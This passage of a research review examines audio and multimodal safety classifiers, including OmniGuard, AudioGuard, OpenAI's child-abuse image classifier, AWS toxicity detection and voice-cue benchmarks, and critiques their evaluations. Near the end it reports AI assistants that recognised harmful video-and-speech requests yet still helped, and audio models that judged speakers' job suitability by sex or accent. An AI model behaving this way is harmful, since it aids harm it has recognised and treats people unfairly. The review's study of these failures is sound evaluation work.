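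OmniGuard's training set has more than 210,000 examples. Zhu and colleagues collected items that already had safety labels, then gave each item and its label to a larger model, which wrote an explanation of the label. They used gpt-oss-120b for text, Qwen3-VL-235B for images and video, and Kimi-Audio for sound. Then they fine-tuned OmniGuard to produce the verdict, the categories and the explanation.

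On three image test sets, the two OmniGuard models had average F1 scores of 74.9 and 75.2. Qwen3-VL, which is more than 30 times larger, also scored 75.2, and GPT-4o scored 66.3. The 7-billion-parameter model that OmniGuard started from scored only 56.3, so training a native model specifically for safety clearly helped here.

The audio results depend heavily on the test. OmniGuard-7B scored 87.8 on a set that Zhu and colleagues made by having a speech synthesiser read written prompts aloud. All the harm in that set was in the text, so a good transcript would have preserved it. On the English part of MuTox, which contains recorded human speech, the model scored only 43.7, though this was still ahead of GPT-4o at 38.7. Qwen-Audio scored 28.0 on the same test despite classifying just 18.9 percent of clips correctly, so even a poor classifier can score well above zero.

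Human voices are only one possible cause of the gap. A set with fewer harmful items tends to produce a lower F1, and detecting toxic conversation is a different task from detecting harmful requests to an AI system. Still, the high score on synthetic speech is poor evidence that the model can judge tone.

Zhu and colleagues also trained versions of OmniGuard that each left out one type of input. The version trained without audio scored 65.1 on audio, averaged over the two tests, almost the same as the full model's 65.8. Leaving out text lowered the score on the synthetic speech. The model's ability to classify harmful speech therefore seems to have come mostly from its other training data, probably the text.

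That result partly supports native classifiers, because a model that can already interpret speech can apply what it learned from labelled text without a separate transcription step. The shortage of labelled recordings therefore matters less than it did when developers had to train a speech classifier from scratch. But a model that learns about harm from text may not learn which tones of voice are threatening.

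In *GuardReasoner-Omni*, a separate project, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) also reject transcription because it discards information. Their guard model takes a user's prompt, which may include images, video or audio, and an AI system's response. It writes out its reasoning before judging the prompt and the response separately.

The training had two stages. In the first, larger models wrote reasoning for 181,000 labelled examples, and the guard learned to imitate it. For the second stage, the researchers had the guard answer the training questions several times and kept only the examples where some of its answers were right and others wrong. They then used reinforcement learning on these hard cases, with the reward

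R = F × (A − C)

F is 1 if the answer follows the required format and 0 otherwise. A gives half a point for the correct verdict on the prompt and half for the correct verdict on the response. C penalises excessive length only when both verdicts are right, so it doesn't encourage shorter reasoning on questions the guard gets wrong. The guard generates a group of answers for each example, and training favours those that score above the group's average.

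The 7-billion-parameter version reached an average F1 of 92.4 on prompts with images, compared with 76.1 for GuardReasoner-VL, an earlier guard for text and images. However, four of the five image benchmarks come from collections that also supplied training examples for the model. The model's F1 for judging responses to prompts with images was lower, at 70.6.

Its average on prompts with audio was 86.0, but that figure conceals large differences:

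| Audio benchmark | GuardReasoner-Omni 7B | Qwen3-Omni 30B |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Jailbreak-AudioBench | 99.95 | 99.8 |
| VA-SafetyBench | 98.5 | 94.9 |
| Nemotron | 80.3 | 82.4 |
| MuTox | 45.4 | 35.2 |

Qwen3-Omni, a general model without this safety training, comes close to the specialised guard on the first two benchmarks and beats it on Nemotron. Most of the 86.0 therefore comes from tests that a general model can already handle. The specialised training helps most on MuTox, where the score is still low.

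### Images of child sexual abuse

The argument for direct classification can be simpler for photographs, because sometimes the picture is the only evidence. OpenAI's free moderation model scores sexual content involving minors only in text. In November 2026 the company released a separate classifier for images of child sexual abuse. A captioning model could replace that classifier only if it could already recognise the abuse and judge that the person was a child, which is the native classifier's job.

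Platforms already compare uploads with digital fingerprints, called hashes, of images that investigators have verified. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) explains that this misses newly created material, which has no hash on file and which sextortion and generative AI keep producing. ROOST, a nonprofit that makes free safety software, worked with OpenAI to launch the classifier and built it into its own moderation tool. OpenAI offers the classifier free to approved organisations that can review flagged images and report them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearinghouse for such reports.

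The classifier takes an image and returns a main signal for abuse material and another for whether the material may be AI-generated. OpenAI (2026) also lists internal signals for severe subcategories of abuse. NCMEC helped design the system, and its access-controlled data from past cases made it possible to train and test the classifier on material that almost no one else can legally hold.

Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate, based on images users had uploaded, that its new classifier would flag 48 percent fewer images than the company's existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones. Each flag would then be about 1.9 times (1/0.52) as likely to be correct, which matches OpenAI's statement that flagged images were about twice as likely to contain abuse. Human reviewers would therefore see far fewer harmless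 images.

Companies that tried the classifier early reported their own results. Reviewers at fal, which hosts generative AI models, confirmed 72 percent of the classifier's high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material. At invideo AI, which makes video software, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. SafetyKit found that the classifier detected 90 percent of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children. The first two figures measure the outcomes of flagged cases and the third measures recall, so they can't be combined into a single estimate of accuracy.

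The classifier also works much less well for some children. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) point out in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that it caught about 61.3 percent of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, against 84.5 to 90.3 percent for the other racial groups that OpenAI reported. They note that American racial categories don't measure physical appearance, so the tags are a rough guide to which images the classifier misses. They also credit OpenAI for publishing the gap, since other developers of these classifiers don't publish model cards and their tools could be better or worse.

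The classifier also performed worse on images of the youngest children, and OpenAI had not yet tested it on video. Direct classification avoids the errors of a speech recogniser or captioner, but an encoder can also be less accurate for some groups than for others.

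## The case for running both and combining the results

Some policies depend on both the words and the voice speaking them. A service might let adults talk about sex but ban sexual speech in a child's voice, or treat a false claim about an election as more serious when it comes in a politician's cloned voice. A transcript omits the speaker's age and identity, while a detector trained to recognise voices misses what was said. Kang and colleagues call these harms compositional and built AudioGuard partly to catch them.

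A single native model could in principle judge both facts, since the waveform contains the words as well as the voice. Kang and colleagues object on practical grounds, citing the cost of labelling recordings for both and the different needs of each service. A voice-cloning company mainly needs to know whether an uploaded voice belongs to a public figure, while a game company mainly needs to know what its players say. An operator would have to prompt one general model differently for each job, which Kang and colleagues expect to make it unreliable. With two paths, the voice-cloning company can run the sound path alone.

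### One rule, step by step

AudioGuard's two paths, SoundGuard for the waveform and TextGuard for the transcript, each produce a vector of scores between 0 and 1. SoundGuard's vector, s, covers more than 6,000 public figures, a child's voice, and harmful sounds such as gunfire, distress and forced entry. TextGuard's vector, c, covers fifteen kinds of risk. A rule r then tests both vectors:

φ_r(s, c) = 1 if s_k ≥ τ_k for every k in S_r and c_ℓ ≥ τ_ℓ for every ℓ in C_r, and 0 otherwise

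S_r is the set of sound cues the rule uses, C_r is the set of content risks, and each τ is a threshold. The rule fires when φ_r is 1. A rule about gunfire alone would have an empty C_r, so the transcript would not affect whether it fires.

Suppose a rule blocks clips that score at least 0.5 for a child's voice and at least 0.5 for sexual content (the scores are invented):

| Clip | Child's voice | Sexual content | Does the rule fire? |
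|---|---|---|---|
| A child talks about homework | 0.94 | 0.02 | No |
| An adult tells an explicit joke | 0.30 | 0.88 | No |
| A child tells the same joke | 0.91 | 0.85 | Yes |
| A child tells it over a noisy line | 0.46 | 0.85 | No |

The rule misses the last clip because a high score on one test can't make up for a narrow failure on the other. An operator could instead multiply the two scores and block anything above 0.25, the product of the two thresholds. That would catch the noisy clip, which scores 0.39, but also block the adult, who scores 0.26.

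Accuracy therefore depends on the thresholds. When Kang and colleagues set every threshold to 0.5, AudioGuard's average accuracy on their own benchmark was 0.866. It was 0.823 at 0.3 and 0.809 at 0.7, but only 0.358 at 0.1 and 0.404 at 0.9. They describe the middle of this range as stable, but an operator still has to find the stable range for its own recordings.

The design also has gaps that changing the thresholds can't fix. SoundGuard scores the clip as a whole, so the child's voice and the sexual words may come from different people. That hardly matters for this rule, since an adult talking explicitly to a child is at least as worrying as a child saying those words. It matters more for a rule that combines a politician's voice with misinformation, which could flag a news report that plays a real speech and then quotes somebody else's false claim.

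SoundGuard doesn't score menace, sarcasm or any other tone of voice either. AudioGuard therefore depends on TextGuard to catch the veiled threat about someone's family, just as a pipeline depends on its text classifier. AudioGuard's results are evidence about identifying speakers and sounds, not about whether a second path recovers tone.

### How AudioGuard performed

Kang and colleagues tested AudioGuard against five audio-language models, including Google's Gemini 3 and OpenAI's GPT-Audio. They used three parts of their new benchmark, AudioSafetyBench, and four existing benchmarks, including AdvWave, which Kang and Li had helped build. AudioSafetyBench has 13,535 items in English, plus translations of some of them. Its speech part pairs risky voices with risky words, its non-speech part contains harmful sounds, and a third part has difficult cases made with the voice generator ElevenLabs.

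Kang and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if the system got both the sound label and the content label right. For clips without speech, only the sound label counted.

| Test set | AudioGuard | Gemini 3 | GPT-Audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AudioSafetyBench, speech | 0.832 | 0.357 | 0.289 |
| AudioSafetyBench, non-speech | 0.876 | 0.749 | 0.720 |
| AudioSafetyBench, ElevenLabs | 0.890 | 0.732 | 0.400 |
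| Average of the four existing benchmarks | 0.876 | 0.836 | 0.823 |
| Average of all seven | 0.871 | 0.740 | 0.672 |

AudioGuard was also faster than either of these rivals. But its lead over Gemini 3 shrinks from 13 points overall to 4 on the existing benchmarks, with or without AdvWave. Most of the advantage comes from AudioSafetyBench, especially its speech part.

In judging the words on the speech part, TextGuard got 93.6 percent of the content labels right and Gemini 3 got 93.4 percent, so nearly the whole gap comes from the voices, where AudioGuard had a large advantage. Kang and colleagues had trained SoundGuard on labelled examples of the cues it had to find, but only prompted the rivals. The prompt asked for the name of any celebrity, and a program checked the reply by exact string matching. Some general models may refuse to name a speaker. OpenAI, for example, trained GPT-4o to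 decline such requests. The prompt also had no field for sounds such as gunfire, and Kang and colleagues don't explain how they scored the rivals on clips without speech.

The comparison is therefore between a system trained for this task and general-purpose models that were not. To isolate the benefit of combining two paths, Kang and colleagues would have needed to train a single audio model on the same labels and test it alongside AudioGuard.

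Their selection of test items also favours systems that use sound. They kept a harmful item only if an off-the-shelf text moderation tool had failed to flag its transcript and human reviewers judged it a clear violation. This is a reasonable way to find hard cases, but it removes the plain insults and threats that a pipeline handles well, so the results can't show how much more harm a sound path would catch on a real service. TextGuard's 93.6 percent also suggests that a text classifier with the right training can detect many of these items from the words.

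There is a more basic problem with the numbers. A system can't get both labels right more often than it gets one of them right, yet some of the published scores imply exactly that:

| System and test set | Joint score | Single-path score |
|---|---|---|
| AudioGuard, ElevenLabs | 0.890 | 0.790 (sound) |
| AudioGuard, Nemotron | 0.913 | 0.862 (content) |
| Gemini 3, Nemotron | 0.900 | 0.723 (content) |
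| Gemini 3, non-speech | 0.749 | 0.573 (sound) |

The gap in the first row is exactly 0.100, so it may be a typing error, but the other gaps are harder to explain that way. On the speech part, all six systems also have identical joint and sound-only scores. This is possible only if no system ever recognised the voice correctly while misjudging the words, even though Audio Flamingo 3 got only 52.3 percent of the content labels right. Perhaps the same figures ended up in both columns, or Kang and colleagues computed the scores differently from how they describe. Until they clear this up, the average of 0.871 is weak evidence for the combined design. The large difference in recognising voices is more believable, because a trained detector should beat a prompted model at that task.

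The joint score also doesn't measure whether a system blocks the right clips, which is what most operators care about. A system that detects a celebrity's cloned voice giving dangerous advice but names the wrong celebrity fails the test, even though it might well have blocked the clip.

### Services that use both sound and words

Amazon has sold a combined design since July 2023, when Amazon Web Services (AWS) added toxicity detection to its speech recogniser. AWS's *Amazon Transcribe supports Toxicity Detection for spoken conversations* (2023) announced that the feature would use tone and pitch as well as the transcript. According to a later AWS service card, which describes how the product works and how well it performs, the software splits the recording into segments and extracts acoustic features from each. It then transcribes the speech, extracts features from the text, and combines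 both sets with the context of the conversation. The customer receives an overall toxicity score for each segment and separate scores for seven categories, such as profanity, hate speech and threats.

AudioGuard scores each path separately and then merges the scores, whereas Amazon merges the evidence before scoring. Amazon's approach could detect a combination of words and tone that nobody has written a rule for, but customers can't see how much the voice contributed. AWS's *Using toxic speech detection* gives a sample result where an angry player demands someone's address and promises to "pull up right now". The segment scores 0.98 for toxicity overall and 0.51 for violence or threat, but the output doesn't show whether the player's tone affected either score. The output also has no score for the speaker's age, so a customer couldn't use it to write the rule about children's voices. AWS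 states that the feature doesn't support detecting child sexual abuse material.

According to AWS's *Detecting toxic speech*, the feature works only in US English and only on recorded files, so it can't interrupt a live conversation. AWS tested it on harmless natural speech from 65 demographic groups, and it correctly passed at least 94 percent of the examples from every group. For toxic speech, AWS used synthetic recordings of statements about 13 identity groups. At a threshold of 0.6, the feature correctly labelled at least 61 percent of the statements for each group.

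AWS then estimates that, over five turns of conversation, the system would detect 90 percent of toxic speakers and wrongly penalise 23 percent of harmless ones. The 23 percent follows from a false positive rate of about 5 percent per turn (1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.23). AWS calls this low, but nearly one harmless speaker in four is a lot for a system that might send warnings automatically. AWS doesn't explain the 90 percent, which is lower than the 99 percent that five independent 61 percent chances of detection would give. It may have assumed that only some of the turns are toxic.

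Using synthetic speech spared people from reading abuse aloud, but it makes the 61 percent figure hard to apply to real players, because synthetic voices may not sound angry the way people do. AWS's *Amazon Transcribe*, the service card for the recogniser as of May 2026, also lists synthetic speech as a use AWS did not design the product for. AWS still offers toxicity detection, but neither card compares the feature with a version that uses only the transcript, so it is unknown how much tone and pitch contribute.

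Two Chinese cloud companies give customers more of the separate results. Tencent Cloud's *Audio moderation output parameter* lists results for the transcript and from a sexual moaning detector, along with a tag for a teenager's voice, each with its own score. A customer could combine these to build the rule about young voices and sexual content. Alibaba Cloud replaced the single model in its first voice moderation service with several that run in parallel on each segment, including a moaning detector. The new service covers 35 languages and returns the transcript along with the risk tags. Neither company's documentation reports accuracy.

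Modulate's supporters criticise moderation by transcript, but Modulate (2026) describes Velma 2.0 as combining what people say with how they sound. The company's dispute with pipelines is therefore over relying on the transcript alone. Velma 2.0 now runs ToxMod, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that its component models form five layers, starting with basic facts such as the number of speakers and the length of pauses.

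ToxMod's record in Call of Duty is the best-known result from a service of this kind. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Hearing the Problem* reports that the number of players exposed to severe toxic voice chat fell by about 50 percent between late August and October 2023. Modulate and the game's publisher, Activision, published that figure themselves. The figure is for an earlier version of ToxMod and includes the effect of any penalties that followed detection, so it can't show how much combining sound and words contributed.

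*MUTEX* (2026), a paper on finding toxic phrases in Urdu, mentions preliminary experiments in which adding an audio classifier raised F1 by 2.3 percent over transcripts alone. Transcription errors had apparently lowered F1 by 8.4 percent, so a better speech recogniser might have helped more than the audio classifier did. The paper gives no details of these experiments.

### What two imperfect checks catch together

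The simplest way to combine two paths is to flag a clip whenever either one does. Suppose the native path misses 30 percent of harmful clips and the text path misses 40 percent. If their errors are independent, both miss 0.30 × 0.40 = 12 percent of them, so recall rises to 88 percent. The false positive rate also rises, to almost the sum of the two separate rates. If each path wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless clips, the combination wrongly flags 1 − 0.99², or 1.99 percent.

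Independence is a strong assumption. Doctors face the same problem when they order two tests for one disease, and medical statisticians have worked out what happens when the errors overlap. *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of tests for an intestinal disease in sheep, adds a covariance term to the product of the two miss rates. In terms of the correlation ρ between the errors, the share of harmful clips that both paths miss is

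m₁m₂ + ρ √(m₁(1 − m₁) m₂(1 − m₂))

where m₁ and m₂ are the miss rates of the two paths. The same formula gives the share of harmless clips that both flag, with false positive rates in place of miss rates. Subtracting that share from the sum of the two rates gives the false positive rate of the combination. For the example above, with the same correlation among harmful and harmless clips:

| Correlation of errors | Harmful clips missed (%) | Harmless clips flagged (%) |
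|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 1.99 |
| 0.25 | 17.6 | 1.74 |
| 0.50 | 23.2 | 1.50 |
| 0.75 | 28.8 | 1.25 |

If the two paths' errors have a correlation of 0.75, adding the text path reduces the share of harmful clips missed only from 30 to 28.8 percent. In a set of 10,000 clips with 300 harmful ones, about the share in Roblox's English test set, adding the text path would catch 54 more harmful clips and flag 96 more harmless ones if the errors were independent. At a correlation of 0.75, it would catch three or four more harmful clips and flag 24 more harmless ones, so about seven in eight of the extra flags would be wrong.

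Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, analysed patients who took a stool test for bowel cancer twice. The first test found nine of ten cancers. If the two tests' errors had been independent, adding the second would have raised recall to 99 percent, but it missed the same cancer as the first, so recall stayed at 90 percent. The second test also wrongly flagged another 48 of the 1,299 patients without cancer. Repeating an identical test is an extreme case, and ten cancers is a very small sample, but the example shows how badly the independence assumption can fail.

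Two moderation paths can make the same errors. Background noise can cause mistakes in both the recogniser and the native encoder, and new slang may be missing from the training data of both. Training one path on the other's output makes shared errors even more likely. If an operator paired Roblox's voice classifier with the text filter that supplied most of its training labels, the two would probably miss many of the same violations.

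Errors can also overlap less than they would if they were independent, which is the best argument for combining a text path with a sound detector. Suppose 60 of 100 harmful clips contain harmful words and the other 40 contain only gunfire or moaning. The text path catches 54 of the 60 and none of the 40, while the sound detector catches 32 of the 40 and none of the 60. Alone, the text path misses 46 clips and the sound detector misses 68. If their errors were independent, both would miss about 31 of the same clips, but here they both miss only 14 because each detects a kind of harm that the other can't.

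An operator can measure how much the two paths' misses overlap by running both on the same labelled clips and counting the harmful ones that both miss. It should also test the better path alone, with its threshold lowered until it flags as many harmless clips as the combination does. If it then catches as many harmful clips as the combination, the second path isn't worth running.

Some rules, such as AudioGuard's rule about children's voices, flag a clip only when both tests are positive. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* shows that the recall of such a rule is the product of the two tests' recalls, again assuming independence. If the sound path recognises the child in 90 percent of violating clips and the text path recognises the sexual content in 85 percent, the rule catches about 77 percent of them. An operator could lower both thresholds to compensate,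 but this would produce more false positives.

Those false positives are rarer than with either test alone, but they affect some speakers more than others. If each path is wrong on 1 percent of clips and the errors are independent, the rule would block an adult discussing homework about once in 10,000 clips, because both paths would have to be wrong. It would block a child discussing homework about once in 100 clips, because the child's voice is correctly detected and only the text path has to be wrong. For an adult who talks about sex, only the child-voice detector can prevent a wrongful block. If it mistakes 2 percent of adults for children, the rule will block about 2 percent of these adults' clips, and probably far more for adults with high voices.

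## What a transcript leaves out of speech

Whether an operator needs to analyse the sound depends on how much evidence of harm the transcript leaves out. It clearly leaves out sounds other than speech, such as the gunfire that AudioGuard's sound path is designed to detect. It is harder to say how much evidence is lost because the transcript doesn't record how the words were spoken.

Information theory gives one firm result. The recogniser computes the transcript from the recording, so the transcript can't contain more information about whether the clip is harmful than the recording does. This is an instance of the data-processing inequality. For a recording A, its transcript T and the correct label Y, it states that

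I(A; Y) ≥ I(T; Y)

where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* defines the difference, I(A; Y) − I(T; Y), as the acoustic surplus. The surplus is close to zero when the task is to spot a home address, and larger when it is to spot a veiled threat.

Suppose 100 people say "it would be a shame if something happened to your family", 30 of them as a threat and 70 in sympathy (the numbers are invented). The recogniser produces the same transcript each time, so a classifier that has only the transcript must give all 100 clips the same label. It makes the fewest errors, 30, by passing every clip. If the threatening and sympathetic voices differ clearly, a classifier that also has the sound could make no errors, and the sound would add 0.88 bits of information per clip about whether the speaker meant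 a threat.

The inequality applies only to a transcript and the recording it was made from. A text classifier that also receives the players' earlier chat messages has evidence that is not in the recording.

### Why the limit says little about trained classifiers

Turgeman and Tirer (2025) prove in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?* that processing the input can never reduce the errors of the best possible classifier, which knows the exact probability of each label for every input. Real classifiers have to learn from a limited number of examples, and Turgeman and Tirer show that processing can help them.

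In their model, each item is a list of d numbers scattered at random around the average for its class. The classifier estimates the two averages from N examples per class and assigns a new item to the nearer one. Its error rate is approximately

Q(√S / √(1 + (1 + d/2S)/N + d/(4SN²)))

Q(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds x, and S measures how far apart the classes are relative to the noise. Now shorten each list to k numbers in a way that keeps everything that separates the classes. S stays the same and k replaces d, so the error falls for any finite N. With S = 4, the formula gives:

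| Examples per class | Error with 1,000 numbers (%) | Error with 100 numbers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 14.4 | 3.8 |
| 5,000 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| Unlimited | 2.3 | 2.3 |

Ten seconds of speech at a common sampling rate is 160,000 numbers, while its transcript is perhaps 25 words. When the harm is in the words, transcription works much like the helpful shortening, and a text classifier can learn from far fewer labelled examples. But a transcript omits tone, so if only tone separates harmful speech from harmless speech, no amount of training data will teach a text classifier to tell them apart. This is only an analogy, because the theorem covers a simple linear step, not speech recognition.

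The inequality therefore doesn't determine which trained system will make fewer mistakes or how large the surplus is in real speech, and an operator would need empirical evidence to answer either question.

### Clips that are toxic only through the voice

Ba, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Content*, built a dataset for this purpose. ToxiAlert-Bench has 32,561 English clips, about 61 hours in all, with labels for where the toxicity comes from:

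| Source of toxicity | Clips |
|---|---|
| Words only | 6,953 |
| Voice only | 6,728 |
| Both | 2,551 |
| Neither (safe) | 16,329 |

The voice-only clips fall into three categories: horror (2,448), sarcasm (2,355) and sexual content (1,925). Ba and colleagues found no stable voice-only pattern in other kinds of harm. As a result, the words contribute to the harm in all 208 clips labelled as threats, so the dataset can't test whether a classifier would catch a threat whose words are entirely harmless.

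About 60 percent of the clips are real recordings from eight existing collections, which include audiobooks, celebrity interviews and scenes from the sitcom *Friends*. Two audio models, Gemini 1.5 Flash and R1-AQA, classified whether each clip was harmful, in what way, and whether the harm came from the words or the voice. GPT-4o turned their descriptions into structured labels. If the two models' results matched, a person briefly checked them. Otherwise, an annotator relabelled the clip.

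For the synthetic clips, GPT-4o wrote sentences that suggested dread, sexual tension or irony without explicit language. The speech synthesiser DubbingX then read them in character voices that Ba and colleagues had picked to sound toxic. Two experts independently labelled every clip, real or synthetic, and agreed well (Cohen's kappa of 0.82).

Ba and colleagues also trained a classifier, ToxiAlert, on this data. It adds two heads to a wav2vec 2.0 encoder. The source head gives one probability that the words are toxic and another that the voice is, while the category head chooses among seven kinds of harm and "safe". They trained the source head first, then the category head, and finally both together with the loss

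L = 0.2 L_source + 0.8 L_category

On voice-only clips, ToxiAlert chose the right category for 91.6 percent of the sarcasm, 97.6 percent of the horror and 98.1 percent of the sexual content. Ba and colleagues also asked general audio models, without training them, whether the words or the voice made each clip harmful. The table gives F1 in percent:

| System | Toxicity in the voice | Toxicity in the words |
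|---|---|---|
| ToxiAlert | 83.3 | 75.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19.6 | 42.7 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 3.8 | 34.8 |
| GPT-4o Audio | 0.3 | 27.3 |

GPT-4o Audio was 71.5 percent accurate at judging whether the voice was toxic. Labeling every voice harmless would give the same accuracy, because the voice is harmless in 71.5 percent of the clips.

### What ToxiAlert may have learned instead

These scores are good evidence that an operator shouldn't expect a general model of that generation to report a toxic voice when prompted. They are weaker evidence that ToxiAlert recognises toxic delivery, because most of the voice-only clips are synthetic. The dataset has 6,408 toxic synthetic clips, and if the experts labelled all of them voice-only, as Ba and colleagues intended, only 320 of the 6,728 voice-only clips are real.

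Ba and colleagues added 6,408 safe synthetic clips, apparently from the same synthesiser, so a synthetic voice doesn't by itself indicate toxicity. But on the same assumption, every toxic synthetic clip is voice-only, compared with about 3 percent of toxic real clips. A model that has classified a clip as toxic can therefore correctly attribute the toxicity to the voice just by recognising the synthesiser.

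The words alone may also reveal which clips are toxic, since GPT-4o wrote the toxic sentences to be ominous or suggestive and the safe ones from neutral or benign prompts. Gemini's results suggest this too. It correctly categorised 58.9 percent of the horror clips, although only about 15 percent of horror clips have toxic words. If the test set has the same mix, Gemini must have recognised at least half of the voice-only horror clips. Yet it rarely attributed harm to the voice, perhaps because it was responding to frightening sentences.

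The published comparison has no transcript baseline, meaning a text classifier trained on transcripts of the clips with the same labels. If such a classifier scored close to ToxiAlert on the voice-only portion, much of the supposedly voice-only harm would be detectable from the words. A stricter test would use toxic and harmless deliveries of the same sentence, so that the words couldn't help at all.

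In *ToxicTone*, Luo, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on 52,062 Mandarin clips from the web, which people had labelled after listening, and included a transcript baseline. F1 was 57.5 percent using transcripts, 60.9 percent using the best sound encoder, and 64.2 percent using both plus an emotion encoder. Another sound encoder, from the same family as the text encoder, scored only 54.0 percent, so the choice of encoder mattered as much as the choice between text and sound.

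Luo and colleagues could hardly have found much harm conveyed only by voice, because they selected clips by their transcripts. Of 770,000 clips, they kept almost exclusively those that a text classifier scored above 0.75 for toxicity, so a friendly sentence spoken in a menacing tone would normally have been excluded before anyone heard it.

Listeners judged 68 percent of the remaining clips harmless, even though the text classifier had flagged them all as suspicious (apart from about 600 that were selected using a list of sexual words). The classifier probably misread the words in some of these clips. In others, the tone may have shown that an insult was a joke, which would help explain why adding sound improved the results. ToxiAlert-Bench has no label for toxic words that a friendly voice makes harmless, so it can't measure this benefit of using audio.

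### Recognising a cue and acting on it

Supporters of transcription point out that a model may make little use of the sound it receives. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* tested four audio-language models on sarcasm in television clips. Gemini 2.0 Flash got 68.1 percent right, compared with 60.0 percent for a strong transcription pipeline, but the other three scored between 52.8 and 61.0 percent. A linear model could recover 83 percent of the variation in loudness and 31 percent of the variation in pitch from the last layer of Ultravox, one of those three. Removing that information reduced Ultravox's accuracy on sarcasm by only 4 percentage points.

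*VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines the same problem in voice assistants. Some of its requests are harmless in writing but call for a different reply because of who is speaking, how, or where. For example, a child asks how to use a power drill, someone with slurred speech asks how to start a car, or an adult asks about violent films while a child is audible nearby. A text model and then a human reviewer checked that each request would be fine coming from a sober adult in a quiet room.

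For each cue, Wang and colleagues made three measurements. They asked the model directly about the cue ("Is the voice in the audio a child or an adult?"), checked whether its ordinary reply took the cue into account, and repeated that check with the cue written out ("The speaker is a child"). A reply counted only if it named the cue and either declined or gave a warning. The results for Gemini 3 Pro, the best of the eight models overall, were:

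| Cue | Identified when asked (%) | Reflected in the reply (%) | Reflected when written out (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child's voice | 83.1 | 39.5 | 85.0 |
| Slurred speech | 92.5 | 76.1 | 92.0 |
| Child in the background | 84.5 | 42.5 | 75.0 |
| Angry speech | 64.3 | 16.3 | 32.0 |

The standard version of Qwen3-Omni had a wider gap. It identified a child's voice in 90 percent of clips but took it into account in 0.5 percent of its replies. All the models had received a reminder that the voice and background might matter, so they would probably do worse in ordinary use.

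Scores on the direct questions may overstate what the models can recognise. Two models scored about 1 percent on the question about children, which suggests that nearly every clip had a child's voice. If so, a model that tended to answer "child" would score well even if it couldn't tell children from adults.

Most of the speech is synthetic, but Wang and colleagues repeated some tests with human recordings of the same scripts. Scores changed by at most 3.2 points, and the ranking of models stayed almost the same. The recordings came from three adults and didn't include children's voices or slurred speech, so the results for those two cues come only from synthetic speech. *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?* (2026), an audit of audio models as judges of spoken replies, also relies mainly on synthetic speech and lists that as a limitation.

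A voice assistant has to detect a child's voice without being asked and change its reply, while an operator can ask a moderation classifier about the voice directly. The benchmark therefore favours designs that detect a cue separately and let a rule, or a text model that receives the cue in writing, decide what to do. That would work better for children's voices than for anger. Gemini 3 Pro identified anger in only 64.3 percent of clips, compared with 91.2 percent for people, and often failed to respond to it even when given the cue in writing.

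The gap between recognising a risk and acting on it extends beyond voices. In *Safety for Whom?*, Han, Jeon and colleagues (2026) found that assistants given video and a spoken request often recognised that the request was harmful and still helped.

Access to the voice also has a drawback, because some of what a transcript omits shouldn't affect a decision. Wang and colleagues had two voices that differed in one feature, such as sex or accent, read the same statement, then asked models questions such as which speaker was better suited to a job. The models stayed neutral only 2.8 percent of the time, or 14.3 percent when the prompt offered a neutral answer. The study didn't test moderation decisions, but a native classifier receives the same irrelevant cues and could learn to rely on them.

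### Training models to use the voice

Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *ParaBridge*, tried to close the gap by training. They first tested the thinking version of Qwen3-Omni, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. A short written reminder to pay attention to the voice and background raised the share of replies that took the cue into account from 14.6 to 29.0 percent, so the model evidently had some of the ability already. But reminders lose their effect in long conversations and compete with other instructions, so the researchers trained the model to behave as if the reminder were always there.

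The model first answers a spoken request without the reminder. At each step t of that answer, the software computes two sets of probabilities for the next word or word fragment, p_t without the reminder and q_t with it. Training then minimises the average difference between them over the T steps of the answer:

L = (1/T) Σ JSD(p_t ‖ q_t)

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. The method needs no human labels, because the model without the reminder is trained to match the model with it.

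They trained on 1,000 requests that involved a child speaking or a child in the background. Without any reminder, the share of replies that took the cue into account changed as follows:

| Cue | Before (%) | After (%) | In the training data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child in the background | 0.0 | 58.6 | Yes |
| Emotion | 0.0 | 55.6 | No |
| Child's voice | 6.1 | 18.4 | Yes |
| Slurred speech | 8.0 | 14.9 | No |
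| Average of six tasks | 14.6 | 40.3 | |

On a separate test of recognising vocal cues, accuracy stayed at 53 percent, so the training made the model act on cues it already recognised rather than recognise more of them. When an adult made the same request, or the speaker sounded calm, the trained model wrongly reacted to a cue in 3.4 percent of cases on average, compared with 6.1 percent for the untrained model with the reminder, so it hadn't simply become more cautious.

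Training closed only part of the gap. The model still ignored a child's voice in more than four-fifths of its replies, despite having trained on that cue. In three-turn conversations involving children, it took the cue into account in only 7.9 percent of its third replies. Training improved another model, MiMo-Audio, only slightly, raising its score for child's voice from 1.8 to 3.1 percent. Wang, Ni and colleagues explain that training had less to teach MiMo-Audio because the reminder had helped it less to begin with.

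The changes within each study are also more reliable than comparisons of absolute scores between studies. With a reminder, the untrained Qwen3-Omni took emotion into account in 29.4 percent of replies in *ParaBridge* but in only 1.3 percent in *VoxSafeBench*.

### The share of harm that only the voice reveals

None of these studies measures how often real violations depend on the voice. In ToxiAlert-Bench, 41 percent of toxic clips are toxic only in the voice, but Ba and colleagues chose that proportion. The real recordings in the dataset suggest a much lower figure, about 3 percent of toxic clips. That could be far too low for voice chat, since threats are rare in audiobook readings and the models that first screened the recordings may have missed toxic voices.

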